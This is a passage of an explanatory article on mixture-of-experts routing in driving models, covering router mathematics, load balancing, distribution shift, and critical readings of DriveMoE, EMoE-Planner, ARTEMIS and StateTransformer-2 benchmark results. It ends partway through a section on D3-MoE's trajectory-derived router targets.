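# Mixture-of-experts routing in driving models and its reliability under distribution shift

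## What a mixture-of-experts driving model is

A mixture-of-experts driving model is a neural network for driving a car that contains several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each input. The scores determine which experts contribute to the output and with what weight. A dense model has no router and uses all of its parameters for every input. The design is best known from large language models, where it adds parameters without adding much computation per input. It may also suit driving because following a lane and braking for a cyclist are rather different tasks, which separate experts might learn better than one network does. The drawback is that the router may fail to select the expert that would have driven best, for example in fog or in a city absent from the training data. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much it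 worsens driving.

### From sensor input to a planned path

*DriveMoE* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) builds on a vision-language-action model. The model takes in images from cameras all round the car, a fixed text prompt, and the car's speed, rate of turn and recent path. It outputs a trajectory, the series of positions that the car should pass through next. The planner in *Safe Real-World Autonomous Driving by Learning to Predict and Plan* (Pini, Perone and colleagues, 2022) takes its input from a separate perception system instead of camera images. This input consists of the positions and sizes of nearby road users, the state of the traffic lights, a detailed map, the car's own motion and the lane that the route prescribes. The planner outputs ten candidate trajectories, each covering four and a half seconds.

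These models learn by imitation. Engineers record people driving, and training adjusts the parameters until the model's output comes close to what the recorded driver did. The trouble starts when good drivers do different things in the same situation. Suppose a truck blocks the lane, and half of the recorded drivers pass 1.5 metres to its left and half 1.5 metres to its right. If training penalises the squared error, a model that always answers with the sideways position $m$ pays on average

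$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m-1.5)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(m+1.5)^2=m^2+2.25,$$

which is smallest at $m=0$, straight into the truck. At a junction the problem is unavoidable, as Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, point out: the same camera image can precede a left turn, a right turn or neither, so no function from image to steering can fit the data. The arithmetic holds exactly only for a model with a single answer and a squared error. A model that generates a spread of trajectories can keep left and right apart, at least in principle, though Yang and colleagues hold that a single network still blurs them.

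Another reason to split up a network is that when one network learns several subtasks, the weight changes that help one subtask interfere with the others. To address this, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained several small expert networks together with a gating network, the older name for a router, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). Their error function gives the largest correction to the expert that already fits a case best, so the experts specialize instead of all working on everything. On a task of telling four vowels apart, mixtures of four or eight experts needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size (1,124 and 1,083 against 2,209 and 2,435). All of them reached the same accuracy, 90% on speakers held out from training.

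Codevilla and colleagues applied a simple form of the idea to driving. Their network has one image-processing part, followed by a separate branch for each navigation command (follow the road, left, right, straight on), and the command selects the branch. In the simulated town used for training, it completed 88% of its trips, against 20% for a network without commands. A network that received the command as an ordinary input, with no separate branches, completed 78%. So most of the improvement came from supplying the command, and the branches account for about five of the 50 trips in that town. The branches did look more useful on a small robotic truck, which missed no turns with them and 11.1% without them. The design has no learned router. A navigation system supplies the command, and the model cannot use the wrong branch as long as the command is correct.

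### Scores, weights and outputs

A learned router has to work out the weights from the input. In its basic form it multiplies the input vector $x$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score, and then turns the scores $s=Wx$ into positive weights that add up to one:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wx),\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The output is the weighted sum of what the experts produce,

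$$y=\sum_i p_i\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. In this form every expert runs on every input, which saves nothing. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made the sum sparse: their router keeps only the $k$ highest scores, and the computer skips the other experts altogether. With this top-k routing they trained language models of up to 137 billion parameters, in which each input used only a handful of the experts.

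Take three experts, each of which puts out a target speed, and suppose the router has produced the scores in the third column.

| Expert | Target speed | Score $s$ | $e^s$ | Probability | Top-2 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 30 km/h | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Yielding | 20 km/h | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Emergency braking | 0 km/h | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0 |

Each probability is the exponential divided by the column's total, about 11.2. Top-2 routing drops the braking expert and divides the remaining two probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again (0.66 / 0.90 = 0.73). The model plans a speed of 24.6 km/h with all three experts, 27.3 km/h with the top two, and 30 km/h with the top one alone. If someone has just stepped into the road, all of these speeds are too high, and top-2 routing excludes the output of the braking expert, the only one that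 was right.

Implementations differ slightly in how they weight the selected experts. Shazeer and colleagues drop the low scores before the softmax, which gives exactly the renormalised weights in the last column. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the variant that keeps the original probabilities, here 0.66 and 0.24, so the output shrinks somewhat when the router spreads its probability across more experts.

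Top-k routing also makes the output jump. Suppose the braking expert's score rises from 0.99 to 1.01 while the yielding expert's stays at 1.0. Braking replaces yielding in the top two, and the planned speed falls from 27.3 to about 21.9 km/h because one score changed by 0.02. Shazeer and colleagues wrote of "theoretically scary discontinuities" and reported no trouble from them in practice, but they worked with text, where a jump in the output doesn't change a vehicle's speed.

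The target speeds are a simplification. In most current models an expert is a block inside one layer of the network, its output is a vector of internal features, and each such layer makes its own selection. Nobody can read "brake" off a single expert. Many designs also include shared experts, which run on every input whatever the router's scores:

$$y=\sum_{s}E^{\text{shared}}_s(x)+\sum_{i\in\text{top-}k}p_i\,E_i(x).$$

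A shared expert is meant to hold common knowledge in one place so that the selected experts don't each have to learn it, according to the survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026). In driving, a shared expert may also help when the router chooses badly, because part of the computation stays the same.

### Load balancing and expert collapse

An expert learns only from the inputs that reach it. Early in training, some experts are slightly better than others by chance, so the router gives them more weight. They then receive more training and improve, and the router gives them even more weight. The end state is expert collapse, in which a few experts receive nearly all inputs and the rest stay untrained. The vowel experiment showed a mild form of this, with all but two or three experts ending every run with a weight of practically zero. The imbalance did no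 harm on such a small task, but it does at scale. Shazeer and colleagues trained a language model with 256 experts, four of them active per input, and no mechanism to balance the load. The busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load, or more than a quarter of all inputs. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was 39.8, compared with 35.6 with balancing.

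Load balancing provides that counter-pressure. One of the two versions that Shazeer and colleagues use adds up the weight each expert receives over a batch of inputs. It then divides the standard deviation of these sums by their mean, squares the result, multiplies it by a small factor, and adds this penalty to the loss. Before the factor is applied, the penalty for three experts is 0 if their totals are equal and 2 if one expert receives all the weight. Pan and colleagues write that the model gets worse at its task if the factor is too large, and that training becomes unstable and experts go unused if it is too small.

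In driving the trade-off is probably sharper, because the data are lopsided. If nineteen of every twenty recorded seconds show lane following, three equally loaded experts must all process mostly lane following, and none can be a pure braking expert. Something similar seems to happen in language models. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 internal features that best predict each expert's selection and grouped them by meaning. In the two models they tested, an expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with one for an expert with a single clear subject and about 17 for random assignment. They suggest that balancing is one of the causes. Their result concerns text, but it is a reason not to assume that an expert in a driving model has a speciality a person could name, unless training imposed one.

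### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and its training inputs. Different kinds of shift cause quite different problems for a router.

A rare scenario is a driving situation with few or no examples in the training data, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. The street, the light and the cameras may be ordinary, but the router has had little chance to learn which expert fits the situation, and that expert has had little training in handling it.

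A model driving in a new place makes familiar manoeuvres in unfamiliar surroundings. Codevilla and colleagues tested their branched network in a second simulated town with a different visual style, and its success rate fell from 88% to 64%. A version trained without random changes to the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the images fell from 80% to zero. Misrouting, which means choosing an expert that does worse than another available one, did not cause either drop, because the navigation commands came from outside the network and were as good in the second town as in the first. A model can therefore fail in a new place even when the routing is correct, so a drop in performance there is only weak evidence that the router is at fault. A new vehicle causes the same sort of change on a familiar street, because its cameras sit at a different height and it turns and brakes differently.

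Bad weather and failed sensors degrade the model's input. The truck experiments tested a mild case, in which the training data came mostly from sunny days and the tests took place under overcast skies. The full model needed an average of 0.67 interventions per run. The version without random image changes needed 39, but the researchers ran it only once to avoid damaging the truck. A failed camera is a more severe case because it removes part of the scene, and if the router uses the same camera, the choice of expert suffers as well as the driving.

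The last kind comes from the car's own errors. If a slight steering mistake puts the car 30 centimetres too far to the right, a position that rarely appears in data from careful human drivers, the model's next output is less reliable and the car drifts further. Codevilla and colleagues countered this by disturbing the steering while a person drove and training on the person's corrections. This made up only 12 minutes of their two hours of data, but without it the success rate fell from 88% to 56% in the training town and from 64% to 22% in the other town. A learned router is also part of this feedback loop, because a poor choice of expert moves the car, and the new position is the input for the next choice.

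### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A closed-loop test can reveal this drift, but an open-loop test can't. An open-loop test gives the model recorded scenes and compares its trajectory with the human driver's. The model's output never moves the car, so every scene is one that a competent driver reached. In a closed-loop test the model drives, usually in simulation, and has to handle the situations its own actions lead to.

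A common open-loop measure for models with several candidate trajectories is minADE, the average distance in metres between the recorded path and the closest candidate. The closest candidate is identified with hindsight, regardless of which one the model selects. An oracle router, a hypothetical router that always picks the expert with the lowest loss, would choose in the same way.

Pini and colleagues showed in an experiment how far this can mislead. The "experts" in their planner are ten candidate trajectories, a looser use of the word than separate sub-networks, and a learned probability for each candidate acts as the router. When they left those probabilities untrained, minADE improved from 0.157 to 0.081 metres. In closed-loop simulation, the same change raised unwanted events, such as near contacts and departures from the route, from 300 to 571 per 1,000 miles. The planner was choosing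 less well among better candidates, and only the closed-loop test detected the poorer choices.

In the same set of experiments, a planner with a single trajectory had 298 events per 1,000 miles, and one with ten, choosing by learned probability alone, had 300. The figure fell to 183 only when the ten-trajectory planner also penalised candidates that would hit another road user's predicted path. (About 100 events appear even when the simulator replays the human driving, because of errors in the recorded positions.) These results show a measurable benefit from the variety of experts only when the collision check helped to choose among them, although the paper concludes that several trajectories help under both ways of choosing.

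Pini and colleagues then used the full system, including the collision check, to drive a car on public roads in Palo Alto. It yielded to cyclists at a junction, passed an unloading truck during a left turn and slowed for a car that cut in. Their evidence from the road is a video of such scenes and a report that the ride felt safe to the passengers. They give no rate of events per mile to compare with the simulation.

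## The case for training a router to pick driving skills

Some engineers give each driving skill its own expert and use labels to teach the router when to select it. They argue that lane following fills most recordings and so dominates the training of a single network, while emergency braking and sharp turns have little effect on its parameters. More recordings of rare manoeuvres may not fix this. Yang and colleagues found that their model without experts drove poorly in rare and difficult scenarios even when the training data contained similar ones. They suspect that different behaviours interfere with each other inside the network, the problem Jacobs and colleagues set out to solve in 1991. If so, a rare manoeuvre needs parameters that training on lane following does not change.

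Separate parameters help only if the router selects them at the right moment, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that. In *Scene-Adaptive Motion Planning with Explicit Mixture of Experts and Interaction-Oriented Optimization*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) say that a router without explicit guidance makes choices that are hard to interpret, confuses similar scenes and overloads some experts. Load balancing can spread the work, but they argue that the extra penalty distorts the loss the model should minimise. With labels, an engineer decides in advance what each expert is for, and the router learns an ordinary classification task. The engineer can also see which expert performs badly and collect more data for it.

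### How DriveMoE selects cameras and skills

Yang and colleagues built DriveMoE by adding two routers to their baseline, Drive-π0, an adaptation of the robot-control model π0. In their experiments, the baseline's image input consists of two successive front-camera frames, and it plans ten waypoints. A conventional controller then sets the speed from the seventh waypoint and the steering from the tenth.

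The baseline generates its trajectories by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a plausible output in small steps. Training mixes a recorded trajectory $A$ with noise $\epsilon$,

$$A^{\tau}=\tau A+(1-\tau)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded trajectory). Given this mixture and the scene, the network learns to predict the difference between the noise and the trajectory. When the model drives, it starts from pure noise and uses these predictions to move towards a trajectory. Different noise can lead to different trajectories, but Yang and colleagues argue that a single set of parameters still reproduces the rare ones badly.

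DriveMoE's first router selects a camera. It receives features of the current front image and the next waypoint on the planned route, and it gives each camera a probability. The model then adds the image from the most probable camera to the two front images. This happens before the most compute-intensive part of the network runs, so the model uses almost no compute on the cameras it leaves out. Yang and colleagues call this part a mixture of experts too, although the router selects inputs rather than sub-networks.

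The camera router has to choose a view without any information from that view. A waypoint to the left is a good reason to use a left-hand camera. But an ambulance approaching from a side street may be outside the front image, and its position is unrelated to the car's route. The router then has no evidence for choosing the camera that shows the ambulance.

The second router selects skills. In each layer of the trajectory generator, one shared expert and six skill experts replace the baseline's single block. Five correspond to the skills that the Bench2Drive benchmark defines: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and responding to traffic signs. The sixth is for leaving a parking space. The router averages the trajectory's tokens, which are the vectors that represent it, and scores the six skill experts on that average, so all parts of the trajectory go to the same experts. If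 the router scored each token separately, neighbouring waypoints could go to different experts, and the start of a braking manoeuvre might come from one expert and the end from another.

For every input, the model runs the shared expert and the three highest-scoring of its six skill experts. Even when the router correctly ranks emergency braking first, two other skills contribute to the plan with smaller weights, so the skills are less separate than the argument for dedicated parameters suggests. Running three skill experts also makes the model more tolerant of routing errors, because the right expert can still contribute when the router ranks it second or third.

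### Training the routers with labels

Both routers learn from labels. For the camera router, Yang and colleagues wrote rules that use the recorded future path, the positions of other road users and the map:

| Situation | Labelled camera |
|---|---|
| Turn at a junction | Front-side camera facing the exit |
| Lane change in the direction of travel | Rear-side camera on that side |
| Passing an obstacle through the oncoming lane | Front-side camera on that side |
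| Merging, or another vehicle cutting in | Side camera facing the merging point |
| Approaching emergency vehicle | Camera facing the vehicle |
| None of these | Rear camera |

The rules take little work to apply because nobody has to label individual images. They can also use information that is unavailable to the router, such as which way the recorded driver went at a junction. The router has to infer the useful camera from a front image and a waypoint.

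The skill labels come from the type of scenario. Bench2Drive has 44 types, such as a pedestrian crossing, a construction site or a left turn without traffic lights, and it assigns them to its five skills. The router's loss for one example is

$$L_{\text{router}}=-\log r_y,$$

where $r_y$ is the probability it gives to the labelled expert. Take the earlier example of someone stepping into the road, in which the router gave the braking expert a probability of 0.10. The loss is then 2.3, and it would fall to about 0.1 if the router raised the probability to 0.9. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a factor, to the loss for the trajectory, so it adjusts the router for agreement with the labels as well as for good driving.

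The formula allows only one correct answer, but 13 of the 44 scenario types appear under two skills in the label table. For example, a pedestrian crossing counts as both emergency braking and responding to traffic signs, and a left turn without lights counts as both merging and responding to traffic signs. The supplement gives no rule for choosing between the two skills. Depending on how the labels resolve these cases, training may penalize the router for selecting a sensible expert.

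Training has two stages. In the first, the labels decide which camera and which expert the model uses, while the routers learn to predict those labels. The overtaking expert trains on overtaking even when the router would have sent the scene elsewhere, so the router's early mistakes can't start the cycle that leads to expert collapse. Yang and colleagues report that using the labels this way makes training much more stable. In the second stage, the routers choose the camera and the expert. If the router sends an overtaking scene to the merging expert, that expert has to produce a usable trajectory and learns from its error. Yang and colleagues expect this to make the model robust to routing mistakes. That seems plausible for mistakes that are common in the training data, but the experts get no practice with mistakes that occur only in unfamiliar scenes.

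How strongly the labels steer the routers depends on the factors that multiply the losses, and the published accounts give different values for these. In the first version of the paper, the first training stage gives the skill loss a factor of 0.03 and the trajectory loss a factor of 1. The supplement to the conference version gives the skill loss a factor of 10, more than 300 times as much. It also changes the batch size from 1,024 to 128 and the number of passes through the data from 15 to 18. Yet both versions report the same final scores to two decimal places. At least one of them probably misdescribes the run that produced those scores, so it is hard to say how heavily the method needs to weight the labels.

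Yang and colleagues are unclear about load balancing as well. They mention a penalty for uneven use of the experts, but their formula for the total loss doesn't include it. They also add noise to the router's scores so that it tries different experts. With labels, some imbalance is intended anyway, since the expert for giving way should receive few scenes if few require giving way.

### Results on Bench2Drive

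Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, with 220 short routes and one difficult situation on each. The driving score is the share of the route that the model completes, multiplied by a factor that falls with traffic violations. The success rate is the share of routes that the model finishes in time and without any violation. In the revised version of their paper, Yang and colleagues report a driving score of 55.85 for the baseline and 74.22 for DriveMoE. The success rate rises from 30.00% (66 routes) to 48.64% (107 routes).

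The driving score rises by 32.9%, although the paper's text gives 22.8%. The smaller figure fits the first version, in which the baseline scored 60.45, and was probably left in by mistake when the table was revised. The paper also calls the results state of the art, but Raw2Drive has a higher success rate in the revised table, at 50.24%, so the claim can hold only for the driving score.

The first version of the paper breaks the results down by skill, in per cent:

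| Skill | Scenario types | Baseline | DriveMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 16 | 29.35 | 34.67 |
| Overtaking | 9 | 36.58 | 40.00 |
| Emergency braking | 12 | 48.83 | 65.45 |
| Giving way | 2 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Traffic signs | 18 | 54.45 | 59.44 |

(The scenario types add up to 57 because thirteen of them count twice.) Emergency braking improves by almost 17 percentage points, far more than anything else, and it is the kind of manoeuvre the argument for separate experts is about. It is rare on real roads, but 12 of the 44 scenario types in Bench2Drive call for it. The training clips come from the same benchmark, so the baseline presumably had plenty of examples. The improvement is therefore better evidence that behaviours interfere with each other than that a dedicated expert can make up for scarce data.

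Giving way has only two scenario types, the fewest of the five skills, and it doesn't improve at all. Two older models in the same table, ThinkTwice and DriveAdapter, reach 50% on this skill, although Yang and colleagues claim the best results on all five. The two scenario types correspond to about ten routes, so each route is worth roughly ten percentage points and the comparison is very coarse. One of the types is yielding to an emergency vehicle, where the camera router often lacks the information it needs. That might explain the lack of improvement, but ten routes are too few to tell.

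The benchmark also measures how smoothly the car drives, and DriveMoE's comfort score is 15.31, slightly better than the baseline's 14.88. Top-k routing can make the output jump when the router switches experts, but both scores are low compared with the 46.01 of VAD, an earlier driving model, so the roughness seems to come from the baseline rather than the routers.

Yang and colleagues also tested the model on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving, using the same skill definitions. The average distance from the recorded path fell from 0.78 metres to 0.74, and the share of planned trajectories that hit something fell from 0.24% to 0.17%. They see this as a sign of strong generalisation to real-world driving, but the test is open-loop, and they write that such tests cannot reflect driving performance.

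### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes one part of a model and measures how much worse the rest performs. The table lists the ablations from the first version of the paper, where the baseline's driving score is 60.45. The fixed-camera entry shows the best result from the three positions Yang and colleagues tried.

| Model | Extra camera | Skill experts | Driving score | Success rate |
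|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | No | 60.45 | 30.00% |
| Baseline with another view | Fixed, front left | No | 65.38 | 33.64% |
| DriveMoE without skill experts | Router, with labels | No | 67.31 | 40.56% |
| DriveMoE without camera router | None | Yes | 68.68 | 42.45% |
| DriveMoE without camera labels | Router, no labels | Yes | 69.71 | 44.09% |
| Full DriveMoE | Router, with labels | Yes | 74.22 | 48.64% |

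(Two of the success rates, 40.56% and 42.45%, don't match any whole number of routes out of 220. They may be averages over several runs, or some routes may be missing.)

The skill experts alone raise the driving score by 8.2 points, and the camera router alone raises it by 6.9. Much of the camera router's gain comes from having another image, since a fixed front-left camera adds 4.9 points. Choosing the camera adds about two more points to the driving score and about seven percentage points to the success rate. Differences of one or two points may be partly due to chance on a benchmark of 220 routes.

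More images alone clearly don't explain the whole improvement. When Yang and colleagues gave the baseline six fixed views, it scored 62.27, slightly less than the 63.26 it reached with front and front-right views. Planning time rose from 240 to 700 milliseconds per plan, compared with 260 for DriveMoE. This is good evidence for selecting a camera instead of processing all of them, at least with this training set of 950 clips.

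On a close reading of the table, the labels matter more than routing itself. The model without camera labels almost certainly includes the skill experts, because it outscores the version that has camera labels but no skill experts. Adding an unlabelled camera router to a model with skill experts and no extra camera gains only about one point, and the labels add another 4.5. The pattern is similar for skills. In the revised paper, DriveMoE without skill labels scores 70.38, about three points above the version without skill experts and about four below the full model. These figures come from two versions of the paper, so the split between the gains from routing and from labels is approximate, but they still support the view that teaching the router is worth the effort.

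Labels might also help without any routing. They give the model information about the situation during training, which a network with a single set of parameters could use too. Codevilla and colleagues' experiment included a suitable control, a network that received the navigation command but had no separate branches. The equivalent here would be a dense model that learns to predict the skill label as a side task while it plans. Without such a model in the comparison, the four points gained from skill labels could come from better assignment of scenes to experts or from better internal features.

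DriveMoE is also larger than the baseline, with 3,008 million parameters against 2,606 million. A dense model of equal size would be the obvious control. There is some indirect evidence that size isn't the main cause, because Yang and colleagues varied the number of skill experts:

| Skill experts | What they cover | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The benchmark's five skills | 73.81 | 47.73% |
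| 6 | The five skills and leaving a parking space | 74.22 | 48.64% |
| 13 | The same six, plus several difficult scenarios | 70.88 | 44.50% |
| 44 | Each scenario type separately | 68.22 | 43.18% |

With one expert for each of the 44 scenario types, the model drives worse than the standard version despite having many more parameters, and it scores less than a point above DriveMoE without any skill experts. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to uneven load. A simpler explanation is that 950 training clips leave each expert with only about 22, and the router has to distinguish between scenarios that look nearly the same. Either way, the result limits the argument for dedicated parameters. Splitting the data protects a rare manoeuvre from interference, but it also prevents its expert from learning from related manoeuvres.

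The amount of training differs too. The supplement lists 80 hours of GPU time for the two-view baseline and "120/80" for DriveMoE, apparently one figure for each of its two training stages. If the two figures should be added, DriveMoE used 200 hours, two and a half times as much as the baseline, and some of its advantage could come from the longer training.

### How often the routers match their labels

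On the validation set, the camera router agrees with its label in 88.85% of cases and the skill router in 65.40%. The camera figure is less impressive than it looks, because the rear camera is the label whenever no special rule applies, so a router can be right in many uneventful scenes just by choosing it. Yang and colleagues don't give the share of uneventful scenes, so we can't tell how many correct answers this accounts for.

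The skill router disagrees with its label in about one case out of three. It has certainly learned something, because always choosing the largest skill would give an accuracy of about 41% at most if all scenario types were equally common. Some of the disagreements come from the labels, which list two skills for thirteen of the scenario types. A router that recognised every scenario type perfectly but had to guess between those two skills would reach about 85%, so the double listings could explain many of the errors but probably not all. Timing may explain others. If the label applies to a whole clip, as labelling by scenario suggests, the correct answer is "emergency braking" even in the seconds before the pedestrian appears.

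A single average can also hide a complete failure on a rare skill. Giving way covers two of the 44 scenario types, so if all types were equally common, a router could get every give-way scene wrong and lose less than five percentage points of accuracy. Because the method is meant to improve driving in rare situations, the accuracy for each skill would be more informative than the overall figure, but the supplement doesn't include it.

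It is also unclear how much a mismatch harms driving. Routing regret is the extra loss compared with the best available expert. Accuracy does not capture this, because it measures agreement with a label and the labelled expert may not be the best one. The model uses three skill experts at a time, and the second training stage has already exposed them to some of the router's mistakes. DriveMoE achieved a driving score of 74.22 with this imperfect router. The mistakes may do little harm, or a better router might raise the score a good deal. Running the benchmark with the labelled expert imposed would help show which is true. The validation scenes are recordings of competent driving, so accuracy may also be lower once the model's own errors have taken the car off course.

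### Scene classes in EMoE-Planner

Zhu and colleagues at the car maker BYD use labels for a simpler classification. Their EMoE-Planner receives the positions of other road users, the map and the route instead of camera images. It sorts scenes into left turns, right turns and straight driving at intersections, straight driving elsewhere, roundabouts, U-turns and everything else. Each of these seven classes has its own expert. Rules assign the labels, and the router learns to predict them with the same kind of loss as DriveMoE's.

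EMoE-Planner has one router, which uses the encoded scene to select an expert once for all four decoder layers. A left turn passes through the left-turn expert in every layer. Because only one expert runs per layer, skills are separated much more strictly than in DriveMoE, where three of six skills contribute.

The chosen class also determines the planner's possible destinations. For each class, Zhu and colleagues grouped the end points of recorded trajectories into 24 clusters. The planner builds its candidate trajectories from the 24 cluster centres of the selected class and picks the candidate with the highest probability. This focuses the search, because the end points of left turns, for example, lie to the front left. It also makes routing mistakes more serious. If the router misclassifies a U-turn as a left turn, the planner uses both the wrong expert and the wrong set of destinations,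 with no second expert to compensate.

Such a mistake may be fairly unlikely, since the map and the route contain most of the information the classification requires. DriveMoE's router has a harder task, because the need for emergency braking can depend on what a pedestrian does next. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often their router is right, so this comparison is a guess.

Zhu and colleagues tested EMoE-Planner on nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving with a simulator. The planner controls the car in a closed loop, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever it does. The researchers prefer this setting because they consider nuPlan's rules for reactive traffic too simple. On the standard test set, Val14, EMoE-Planner scored 93.06 out of 100, compared with 89.87 for DiffusionPlanner, the next-best learned planner without a correction step after planning.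 Replaying the human driver's trajectory scores 93.53. On a set of harder scenes, the scores were 80.12 for EMoE-Planner, 75.99 for DiffusionPlanner and 85.96 for the human replay. On a third set, Test14, EMoE-Planner led the best learned competitor by less than one point.

The experts contribute only a small part of this lead. When Zhu and colleagues removed the explicit mixture of experts, the Val14 score fell from 93.06 to 92.33, still about two and a half points above DiffusionPlanner. Other parts of the design probably account for most of the lead, including a training loss that gives full weight to the moments when the car's path crosses another vehicle's. Separate branches also made only a small contribution in the experiment by Codevilla and colleagues. A separate expert for each direction seems to add little when a model already has the route as an input.

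The results for individual classes show that a dedicated expert doesn't make up for scarce data. U-turns had 17,050 training samples, from a pool of three million across all classes, and the planner scored 85.20 on them. A separate U-turn expert avoids interference from straight driving, but it has very little to learn from. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that rare classes may have weaker experts and propose to collect or generate more data for them. The labels help here because they identify which class needs the data.

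One failure that Zhu and colleagues describe in detail is harder to fix in this way. On a narrow two-way road, an oncoming vehicle moves partly into the car's lane, and the planner fails to avoid it. The human driver in the recording accelerated and got past before the gap closed. Zhu and colleagues attribute the collision to the scarcity of such encounters in the training data and the lack of room to swerve. The scene classes probably don't help either, since six of them describe the road layout or the planned manoeuvre and the seventh collects everything else. The router could correctly classify the scene as going straight and select an expert trained almost entirely on uneventful driving. An expert for head-on encounters would need its own class, which an engineer would have to think of before training.

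## Routers that learn the division of driving from data

To avoid depending on a fixed list of skills, several research groups train the router without human labels such as DriveMoE's. The router can instead learn which expert should handle what from the error of the planned trajectory, the shape of the recorded one, or a measure of how well each option would have driven. The choice of training signal affects what the experts become good at.

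### Routers trained only by imitation

The simplest method trains the router and the experts together on the trajectory error. If giving an expert more weight brings the plan closer to the recorded path, training raises that expert's weight for similar inputs. *ARTEMIS* (Feng, Xi et al., 2025) uses this method in a planner that generates eight waypoints, half a second apart, one after another. The planner selects experts anew for each waypoint, so one expert can begin a right turn and another can finish it.

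The ARTEMIS router receives the waypoint's number, the car's navigation command, velocity and acceleration, and a vector that represents the current state of the plan. Camera and lidar features reach the router only through this vector, which the experts update at every step. At the first waypoint, the router's input may therefore contain little information besides the command and the car's own motion.

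At each step the model runs one shared expert and the two highest-scoring of five others. Feng and colleagues left out load balancing. Their training data contain more than 50,000 samples of driving straight on, over 20,000 left turns and fewer than 10,000 right turns, and they argue that forcing equal loads on such data would hinder specialisation. Codevilla and colleagues had used the navigation command to select the expert, but Feng and colleagues decided against this because the driver does not follow the command in some recordings.

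The planner was tested on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded city driving that scores a four-second plan on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping safe distances, comfort and progress. Other road users don't react to the plan, so the test falls between open-loop and closed-loop.

| Version of ARTEMIS | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learned router | 87.0 |
| Best single expert, always active | 86.2 |
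| Average of the five single experts | 84.4 |
| Experts selected by navigation command | 83.5 |
| No mixture of experts | 82.9 |
| Worst single expert, always active | 81.9 |

The mixture adds 4.1 points, but always using the best single expert adds 3.3, so selecting experts at every waypoint contributes only 0.8. (The true figure may be slightly higher, because finding the best expert required the test results.) Most of the gain must come from elsewhere, perhaps the shared expert or the larger number of parameters. Feng and colleagues conclude from the same figures that the router is necessary. They support this with example scenes, including a roundabout where four of the five experts head off to the right, one goes round correctly, and the final plan mostly follows that one. Nobody had labelled roundabouts, so the scene shows what a learned division can achieve, but it is a single, selected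 example.

It is unclear whether selecting experts at every waypoint is worth the added complexity. *DeltaForge* (2026) selects experts once per input clip, on the grounds that a single trajectory involves one scene and one vehicle, so switching within it adds complexity without benefit. The closest test in ARTEMIS is a version without point-by-point generation, which scores 84.0, three points below the full model. That version also no longer bases each waypoint on the previous ones, so the drop can't be attributed to the routing.

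In *Generalizing Motion Planners with Mixture of Experts for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) leave still more to training. Their planner, StateTransformer-2, uses an architecture from large language models. It converts the map, the other road users and two seconds of the car's past motion into a sequence, then continues it with a plan for the next eight seconds. Every layer has its own router, which receives that layer's internal features and selects two of eight experts. There are 28 possible pairs per layer, and the largest planner they tested in closed loop has 32 layers, which makes about $10^{46}$ possible routes through the network, too many for engineers to give each one a meaning.

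Sun and colleagues suggest that the experts represent different driving goals, such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and that the routers balance these goals. This suggestion is plausible but untested. They train the model only to imitate recorded driving and don't report which experts are active in which scenes.

The planner does perform well in unfamiliar situations. On InterPlan, a closed-loop test that adds situations such as a crash site in the middle of the road, the 800-million-parameter version of StateTransformer-2 scores 46.03, compared with 41.61 for the partly rule-based PDM-Hybrid and 30.53 for the learned planner PlanTF. The 100-million-parameter version, which has the same number of experts per layer, scores 42.13. Most of the lead over PDM-Hybrid therefore came with the increase in parameters, and a dense model might have gained just as much from it.

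The closed-loop tests of StateTransformer-2 do not include a dense model of the same size. They compare it with its dense predecessor, which has 16 million parameters, a fiftieth as many, and a different decoder. On nuPlan's Val14 set, StateTransformer-2 scores 93.91 and the predecessor scores 45.06. An open-loop table gives a fairer comparison, in which a dense predecessor with 124 million parameters scores 88.0 and StateTransformer-2 with 100 million scores 88.56. The average distance from the recorded path also falls from 1.78 to 1.55 metres. This is a real improvement, but the change of decoder could explain it as well as the experts could. Neither ARTEMIS nor StateTransformer-2 was compared with random routing.

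### Router targets from recorded trajectories

*D3-MoE* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the ARTEMIS group, criticises this kind of training. It argues that a router without supervision produces experts with no physical meaning, and that manual scenario labels can't cover the endless variety of traffic. It instead computes the router's targets from what the recorded driver did.

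For each recorded trajectory they calculate the change of heading, the largest sideways displacement, the average speed and the average acceleration. A clustering algorithm sorts the first two measurements into five groups, from sharp left to sharp right, and the last two into braking, cruising and accelerating. Each group has its own expert. The target probability for expert $k$ is

$$\hat y_k=\frac{e^{-D_k^2/2\kappa}}{\sum_j e^{-D_j^2/2\kappa}},$$

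where $D_k$ is the distance from the trajectory to the centre of group $k$, in standard deviations of that group, and $\kappa$ sets how soft the targets are. Take $\kappa=1$ and a gentle bend that lies 1 standard deviation from the centre of "left", 1.5 from "straight" and far from the rest. The two exponentials are 0.61 and 0.32, so the targets are 0.65 for the left expert and 0.35 for the straight one. An ordinary label would have to call the bend one or the other.

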